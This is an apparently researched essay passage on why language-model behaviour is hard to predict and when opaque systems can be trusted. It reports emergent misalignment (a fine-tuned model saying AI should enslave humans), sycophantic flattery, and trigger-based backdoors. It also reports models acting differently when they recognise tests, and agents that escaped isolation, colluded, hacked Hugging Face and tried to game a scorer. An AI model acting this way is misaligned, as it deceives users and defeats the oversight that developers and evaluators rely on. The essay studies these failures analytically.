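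Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the graphs, but a smooth curve that researchers find afterwards is not a forecast. A developer would have to choose the right measure in advance and predict it very precisely, since raising accuracy per token from 90% to 95% raises accuracy on a whole ten-token answer from about 35% to 60%. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that scaling laws do not reliably predict performance on specific tasks. No measure helps to predict behaviour that nobody has thought of testing for.

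### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for simple code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in Nature, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment.

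In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the study's researchers, explains that the team compared several other training sets. Secure code produced no misalignment, and the same insecure code produced little, if any, when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

Evans suggests that each step of training on flawed code makes the assistant a little more malicious in general, because a malicious assistant is much more likely than an honest one to slip a flaw into a beginner's code. The model could have learned to be malicious only when writing code, but no example in the training data pushed it to stay honest elsewhere.

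A rough calculation with Bayes' rule illustrates the argument, although gradient descent doesn't literally apply that rule. Suppose a model starts with 99% of its weight on an honest assistant and 1% on a malicious one, and that they hide a flaw 1% and 80% of the time. After one example with a hidden flaw, the malicious assistant's share is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 45%

After two examples it is over 98%. But if the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would write it about equally often, so the example favours neither. This matches the result of the comparison.

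### Looking for the malicious assistant inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then looked for a mechanism. They found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same broad effect as training on insecure code, and that reinforcement learning could produce it too. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they picked the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour.

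Wang and colleagues called the most effective of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model learned morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened them because they made those answers more likely.

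Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is a partial explanation. Different sets of bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour, and that explaining it may require work on circuits.

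### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The features gave an earlier warning than tests of behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, their tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the answers were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

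However, they had chosen this feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. They also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but they don't know whether they could have used this method to tell which of the 100 mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by identifying the relevant directions before anyone has made a misaligned model. This suggests a developer could have found the risk in advance, provided they already suspected that they should look for characters.

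Trial runs on small models might have given false reassurance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one run. Training data matter as well as size, since Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, had produced misaligned answers 40% of the time in a model with 14 billion parameters.

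Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The effect still appeared on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, but at a rate of 6%.

Researchers disagree about when misalignment appears during training. Evans reports that it rises gradually, with a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models visible very early. Schreiber and Goldstein find that it comes late. In one of their runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill after 8 of about 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Differences in how misalignment was measured may explain some of the disagreement, as in the dispute over sudden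 abilities. Evans' team tracked the logarithm of the probability of misaligned answers, which shows small changes long before such answers are frequent enough to be statistically significant in a sample.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the phenomenon is robust. Its experiments also produced misalignment, and a few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately, but most of that apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. If a detail such as response length can change the outcome, developers need to test the exact data they plan to use, since results from similar data may not carry over.

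### A love of cats, passed on through numbers

In the same year, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through text that doesn't mention it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers give a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that tells it to love cats. This "teacher" then continues thousands of number sequences. The researchers remove anything related to cats from its output and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

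Blank and colleagues trace this mainly to one direction in the activations. They ran the model on many prompts with and without the instruction to love cats and took the average difference:

v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral one)

Researchers call such a difference a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding v to a model that had not been given the instruction made it produce numbers that passed on the preference. Removing v from the teacher, while leaving the instruction in place, prevented nearly all the transfer. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in almost the same direction as v. The vector affects both which numbers the model chooses and what it says about animals, so a student that learns to imitate the numbers also acquires the preference.

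The link between the two effects differs from model to model, which explains why the teacher and student usually have to start from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a nearly random function from preferences to numbers. This view would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

This account explains enough of the mechanism to predict which preferences will spread. Before any fine-tuning, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly each of 16 animals' vectors could change the original model's stated preference. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of this effect had a correlation of 0.75 with the student's later preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and the students did not learn those preferences. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, but the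 preference appeared when the team trained the student for longer.

The conditions under which it happens are still in dispute. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original table of parameters W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. But they had used the same learning rate for every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used the best learning rate for each rank and found that the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which studied models that also make images, found that students drew cats more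 often than the original model did, even when all the students' parameters were trained. The effect therefore isn't purely a product of LoRA, though LoRA seems to strengthen it.

Studies also disagree about the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not pass on the preference, because a few parameters with huge gradients outweighed the small, consistent signal. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately, did pass on the preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the effect without such an optimiser by using a stronger version of the experiment.

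A well-informed researcher might have guessed that something like this was possible. *Subliminal Steering* points to a 2019 precedent in which an image-recognition network learned to classify ordinary pictures by training on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. But inspecting the number sequences would not have revealed the preference, and before 2025 a developer had little reason to check a model's favourite animal after training it on numbers.

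### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to changes in training but did not identify what had changed inside the model. The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company was less certain how much each change contributed. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, it says only that each "may have played a part"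 and had looked beneficial on its own.

This case was the easiest of the three to foresee. People tend to approve of responses that agree with them, so rewarding a model for approval clearly risks teaching it to flatter. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers said before the release that the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style, without explicitly telling them to check for sycophancy. Its automated tests did not catch the problem, and users in trials liked the new version. The company gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns. A test for flattery would have helped, and more knowledge of the mechanism might have helped too.

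### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a developer does know which failure to look for and runs n tests without seeing it. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so

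p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, a thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is probably below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

A failure rate of one in a million still produces many failures in a popular product. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026. If each had one conversation a week, there would be about 1,000 failures a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each failure does, which is far greater for dangerous medical instructions than for a clumsy translation.

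Engineers of critical systems have known this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the requirement that a civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

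t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 perfect hours, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, engineers would first have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Applied to conversations instead of hours, the same formula gives a model with three million failure-free tests a 0.3% chance of getting through a billion conversations without a failure.

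Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because testers find frequent faults first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures grew 3.7-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so the evidence from earlier testing no longer fully applies. This is a serious difficulty for language models because further training can change behaviour far from what it targets, as Betley and colleagues showed.

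A record of success is weaker evidence of future success than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company whose last ten models were all safe enough would have a one-in-twelve chance of failing with the next, even if the new model were comparable to the old ones.

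Their formulas do allow a strong claim if the engineers have good reason for confidence before testing starts. In other branches of engineering, this confidence comes partly from safety margins and a well-understood theory of how the system behaves. For example, a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Software has no such guarantee, because a tiny change in the input can completely change the result. A verified explanation of a language model's mechanism could provide some of the missing confidence, but existing explanations cover too little of the model.

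In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion but denied having set a fixed limit to what tests can prove. They wrote that faster computers had made long tests cheaper, so doubts about the test itself now mattered more, such as whether the program that checks the results is right. Developers can also run millions of conversations with a language model automatically, but another model usually has to judge them. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 responses, the scores agreed only moderately. If a judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses one kind of failure completely, the tests provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs, however many are run.

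### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and a fair sample of real use. Three million tests made by rewording 3,000 prompts might provide little more evidence than 3,000 tests, which would support a limit of only one in a thousand.

Unfamiliar conditions can make the prediction even less reliable. Suppose that 0.1% of real conversations are of a kind the developer didn't test, and that the model fails in 1% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, which is ten times the limit the developer inferred from three million tests without a failure.

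Experiments on fine-tuned models show how easily tests can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Evans describes a version of the insecure-code model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so no number of tests without the trigger would have revealed the problem. A system prompt that looks harmless can have a similar effect. Nief and colleagues used the model's standard system prompt when training a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

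Evaluation awareness is a special case of changed conditions in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models can often distinguish tests from real use, but it doesn't show that doing so changes their behaviour.

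If a model does act on it, the arithmetic changes completely. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, and fails at a rate f whenever it doesn't recognise a test. The tests then measure

(1 − r) · f

If r is 99% and f is one in 10,000, the measured rate is one in a million. The developer would predict 1,000 failures in a billion weekly conversations, when the true number would be about 100,000. If r is 100%, the tests give no information about f. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the error comes from the difference between tests and use. Developers can make tests more realistic or study real conversations. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but this again requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

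### Working out a motive afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research and published its report on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

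The investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why the agents had acted as they did. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR instead concluded from its reconstruction that their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This fits *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents worked for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheating.

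A motive in this sense is the goal that best accounts for what the agents wrote and did, but it does not explain the mechanism. The evidence for it was also imperfect, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The general kind of behaviour was foreseeable. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described agents escaping their restrictions to cheat on tasks. But knowing that agents sometimes cheat was not enough for OpenAI to predict that hundreds of them would cooperate to do it. METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the motives.

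## Is it reasonable to trust a system whose mechanism is unknown?

People rely on a system when they act as if it will work, but trust usually involves more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Annette Baier's view that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed. If an alarm clock breaks, its owner may oversleep but has not been betrayed. The newer version of the entry adds that trusting someone involves relying on them to be able and willing to do something.

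It is unclear whether a language model can be "willing" to do a task, as well as able. But unlike a malfunctioning alarm clock, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working competently towards something OpenAI had not asked for. People who rely on such a system therefore have to ask both how often it makes mistakes and what it might do instead of the task. They also have to trust its developers in the ordinary sense, since developers can mislead the public about their tests.

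The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether people still trust someone they monitor closely. If they don't, a company that checks every answer relies on its model without trusting it. The practical dispute is about relying on a model when nobody checks each answer, which is what most people mean by trusting a machine.

Reliance and trust can both be unjustified. Someone may trust a model only because it writes confidently, and be lucky that the answer is right. How much evidence a person needs also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, B the benefit of acting on a right answer and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting on the answer without checking is better than ignoring it if

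pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

If a bad film recommendation does as much harm as a good one does good, relying on the system is reasonable when p, the probability that it is right, exceeds 50%, but p has to exceed 99% if a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Philosophers disagree about whether people can know p well enough without knowing the mechanism.

### The case for tested reliability

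In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque systems in medicine. He accepts that a structural engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will hold, because engineers know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Acting on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong.

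London concludes that when people know little about the causes involved, they should judge a system by carefully testing its results. Suppose 100 scans show a cancer, and one system finds 95 of them while another that is easier to understand finds 90. Anyone who prefers the second system has to show that being easier to understand has a benefit that outweighs the five extra missed cancers.

His conclusion comes with strict conditions. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy, and he wants hospitals to compare it with current care in trials and keep auditing it. His argument therefore supports trusting a system for a particular task, but not for everything else it can do.

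Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give a more general argument, which they call computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, in reply to Humphreys' point that nobody can follow every step of one. It has three premises:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.
2. A computer process can do this even if nobody can survey its steps.
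3. People can find evidence of its reliability outside the process itself.

It follows that scientists can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation. The first premise comes from Alvin Goldman, whose theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons for relying on a method, so they add the third premise. They list four sources of such reasons. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements (verification and validation), see whether models with different structures agree (robustness analysis), look at the method's past successes and failures, and consult experts. Each of these sources needs its own justification, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of justification ends.

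Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Language models satisfy some of the theory's requirements better than others. Developers can verify that their code trains a network as they intended, but they have no equations that define a good answer to an arbitrary question. They can validate a model's output wherever someone knows the right answers. Past success is weaker evidence of reliability after an update, because the new model may behave differently.

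Agreement between models is useful only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions and are wrong on only 1.2% of those. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. Models that learn from similar text may well share many of their mistakes, so their agreement can look like much better evidence than it is.

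The hardest problem for this theory, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process has to be reliable. A language model's process could be described as "answering questions" or, more narrowly, as "answering questions about children's doses of a rare drug". If 1% of questions are about those doses, a model could be right about 98% of all questions but only half of the dosing questions. The problem is less serious for a weather simulation, which does one well-defined job. With a general-purpose model, people need to know which differences between questions affect its reliability, and an explanation of its mechanism might help them find out.

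In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued against treating interpretability as valuable in itself. People want it for other purposes, she pointed out, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and they can often achieve these by other means. For example, an employer can check a hiring system for discrimination by comparing how it treats different groups, without examining its parameters. She is right that people should say what they want an explanation for, but other means may not always be available. If a model might recognise tests and behave differently in them, comparing its outputs may not be enough.

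### The case against relying on tests alone

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read, instead of adding explanations to models they can't. Her argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation that simplifies a model must sometimes be wrong about it, because otherwise people could use the explanation in place of the model.
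2. People affected by an important decision need to be able to find its errors.
3. For many such decisions, a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.

An organisation that uses the opaque model anyway therefore imposes a risk for little or no benefit. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. In data from one county in Florida, it was about as accurate as a readable model with three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences. COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret, but its complexity also matters. If clerks enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error on a form is

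1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

A defendant who can't see how the score depends on those items has no way to tell whether an error mattered.

Rudin also shows how an explanation can predict a model's outputs and still be false. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula, which included race, to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula can use race to imitate a system that doesn't use it. Such a formula would mislead anyone trying to correct the system. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works.

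Rudin's third premise is the weakest when applied to language models. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data, where each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age. Nobody has built a readable model that can translate or hold a conversation as well as a commercial language model, and the readable networks that Gao and colleagues trained needed far more computing power for the same ability. Rudin's proposal allows for this, because she suggests banning an opaque model from certain important decisions only if a readable one performs equally well. That rule would count against using a language model to predict arrests, but it would allow using one to translate a letter.

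The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls answers without explanations "intellectual debt", because people gain the benefit now and postpone the work of understanding. He accepts that this is often worthwhile, and that it would be silly to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism. But he worries about what happens as such debts accumulate. Without a theory, people don't know where a system's gaps are. For example, students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole.

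Systems can also interact badly. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used pricing programs for the same biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round raised prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. A biologist worked out the cause from a few days of prices because each program followed a simple rule. If both sellers had used opaque models, he might have seen the same rise and been unable to explain it. But understanding their own programs would not have been enough for the sellers to prevent the problem, because neither knew the other's rule.

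### A right to know the reasons

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that even a perfectly reliable system might treat people unfairly by leaving them unable to respond to its decisions. People have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy when powerful institutions make decisions about them that they can't avoid. Informed self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and challenging mistakes. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, so she argues that people have a right to explanations if these are necessary to protect it and institutions can provide them without too great a burden.

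Her first case is from Washington, D.C., where schools used a complex and secret model to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Publishing the model's overall accuracy would not have helped a teacher who thought it had got her case wrong. London's and Durán's positions don't answer this objection, because a system can be reliable on average and still make a mistake that one person has good reason to contest.

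Vredenburgh thinks people need the relevant rules and the reasons for applying them, and sometimes an account of what they could change to get a better result. She doesn't ask for a description of the mechanism. To keep costs down, she would accept general descriptions of the rules, with free help from experts. For a neural network, she suggests fitting a simpler model with explicit rules and checking how well its outputs match the network's.

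This suggestion conflicts with Rudin's first premise. If the simple model matches the network in 90% of cases, and an agency refuses 100,000 claims, the simple rules could fail to account for around 10,000 of the refusals. Some of the other claimants could still be given a reason that played no part in the decision. An approximate rule may be good enough for public debate about a policy, but someone preparing an appeal needs the actual reasons for the decision.

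*No right to an explanation* rejects most versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Vredenburgh defends a right to an explanation only from institutions that people can't avoid, so her claim doesn't cover a chatbot's restaurant recommendation. Within those limits her case is strong, because people who don't know the reasons for a decision often can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

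### Evidence about the subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan asks whether scientists can use a model to understand the world. She distinguishes knowing how the model works internally from having evidence that connects it to its subject. According to *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025), Sullivan holds that a model shows only how something could possibly happen until scientists reduce "link uncertainty", the lack of such evidence.

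Doctors already have evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to disease, which gives us good reason to think that a model that recognises skin cancer from photographs is detecting signs of the disease. Sullivan contrasts such cases with a network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. Even if the network predicts well, its success doesn't show that faces differ in the way its designers claimed, because it could be picking up on how people pose or groom themselves. The two networks may be equally opaque, but the second result is much harder to interpret because it lacks similar supporting evidence.

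A fluent answer from a language model is weak evidence about the world, because training connects the model's outputs to text, and text is only as accurate as its writers made it. When a model proposes a mathematical proof, a program can check each step, so people can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it. But there may be no comparable way to check a model's prediction that a new policy will reduce crime.

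In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that greater inductive risk, meaning the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion, calls for both more validation and more transparency. This is more plausible than treating a model's internals as either irrelevant or always necessary for trust. Outside evidence often provides most of the grounds for trust, but when it is incomplete and mistakes could do serious harm, knowing what a model depends on can help people decide where to look for errors.

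### How far does the comparison with medicines hold?

Drugs with unknown mechanisms are common in medicine. Zittrain points out that the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, says its mechanism is unknown. Regulators allow such drugs based on other evidence about them, so the comparison supports trust in a language model only as far as developers can provide similar evidence.

Controlled trials are the most important part of that evidence. Researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or an alternative, so the groups differ only by chance before treatment. The trial can show that the drug causes an improvement without showing how. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by randomly assigning workers to use it or not and measuring the finished work. This tests the person and model together, which is often what matters. A benchmark score is closer to a laboratory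 result, since it leaves out how people use the answers. London notes that about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials before approval fail there, despite promising earlier results.

A medicine also stays the same after its trial. Manufacturers have to produce the same compound in every batch, and a new compound needs new evidence. But a company can replace the model behind a product name within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. An organisation can avoid this difference by using one fixed version of a model, especially an open one that runs on its own computers, and repeating its tests before any change. It would also have to keep the system prompt and connected tools fixed, since these can alter the model's behaviour.

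Regulators approve a medicine for a particular condition and dose. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for other conditions, but its range of uses is still narrow. A general assistant has no comparable limit, and success on one kind of request is poor evidence of success on an unrelated one. Organisations can reduce this problem by restricting a model to one task, such as sorting incoming letters by subject. The surrounding software has to enforce that restriction alongside the model's instructions, because the model may not follow them.

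After a drug is approved, doctors and patients report side effects, and companies sometimes withdraw it. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Developers of language models can act faster because they can record every conversation with their systems. OpenAI began to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days of releasing it. But users complained about the flattery because they could see it. If a model wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the refusal can look just like a correct one, so nobody may report it. An update also reaches everyone at once, while a new drug usually spreads more slowly.

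The comparison between models and drugs is weakest where a model can recognise a test and might behave differently. A molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Patients' expectations can affect a trial's result, so researchers don't tell them who has received the drug. Developers can't be sure that a capable model won't recognise a test, and running more of the same tests doesn't help.

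Medicines have a second advantage over language models, which London's examples tend to obscure. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, pharmacologists can usually measure how much of it reaches the blood, how long it stays there and how its effects change with the dose. People's bodies are also similar enough that researchers can learn about one group from results in another. Prompts have no known equivalent of a dose, and a small change in wording can sometimes produce a very different answer.

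The comparison therefore holds best for a fixed model that does one limited task, under conditions like those of its trial, while someone follows up the results. It would then be inconsistent to accept lithium but reject the model just because the model's mechanism is unknown. A general assistant lacks most of these safeguards. So does an autonomous agent that can act on other computers, and it can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

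### Do explanations help people to decide?

Many arguments for explanations assume that people will use them to notice mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with about 1,600 crowd workers, who judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission test questions. An AI system about as accurate as the workers gave them recommendations, and some groups also saw explanations. The workers did better with the system's help than without it, but the explanations brought no further improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

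This effect can improve decisions without making anyone a better judge. Suppose a system is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If they correct every answer they reject, their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%

Now suppose explanations raise both rates of acceptance by ten percentage points:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%

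People are right more often with explanations, but they would do just as well by accepting every answer. If the system were right only half the time, their accuracy would be 65% with or without explanations. A study that reports only an improvement in accuracy can't show that explanations helped people tell good answers from bad ones.

Some explanations do help. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. When the maze was hard, explanations that made the answer much easier to check reduced overreliance. Higher payments for correct answers also made people more careful. These results suggest that people ignore explanations partly because checking them takes too much effort for the likely benefit.

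Language models make the problem worse because they can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when they came with explanations. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The finding about sources fits Sullivan's position, because sources are evidence about the subject rather than the mechanism.

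Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. An explanation that reflects the model's measured confidence can therefore be more useful to a reader than a longer one.

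Newer models make fewer mistakes on many of these tasks, but people don't necessarily get better at spotting the ones that remain. Expertise offers only partial protection. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The less experienced groups were right 25% of the time or less when the suggestion was wrong.

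*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That is possible, especially where an explanation points to something the clinician can check, such as a spot on a scan. But a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. Adding a human checker to an opaque system therefore does not automatically make it safer, particularly for yes-or-no decisions.

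### Drafting a letter

Suppose a housing charity uses a language model to draft letters to landlords. A caseworker gives it notes about a leaking roof, reads the draft, corrects it and signs the letter. She can see whether the letter is clear and check its statements against her notes, so she doesn't need to know which attention heads matched the verbs with their subjects.

Evidence matters more here than an explanation of the output. If the draft cites a housing regulation, the caseworker needs a link to the regulation, and she has to open it. A paragraph about why the model chose that regulation could make her more confident even if the citation is wrong. Knowing how the model was trained helps somewhat, because she can better judge what to look for. A model that learned to imitate common text may reproduce common mistakes about the law.

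Her check reduces the risk only by the share of errors she finds. If 4% of drafts contain a serious mistake and she catches three-quarters of them, 1% of the letters still go out with one. The charity can estimate these figures by planting known mistakes in a few drafts and seeing how many its staff correct. If careful checking takes longer than writing a letter, the model saves no work. In this kind of use, it is reasonable to rely on an unexplained mechanism as long as the checker can see the errors, the checks actually happen and a missed error can be put right.

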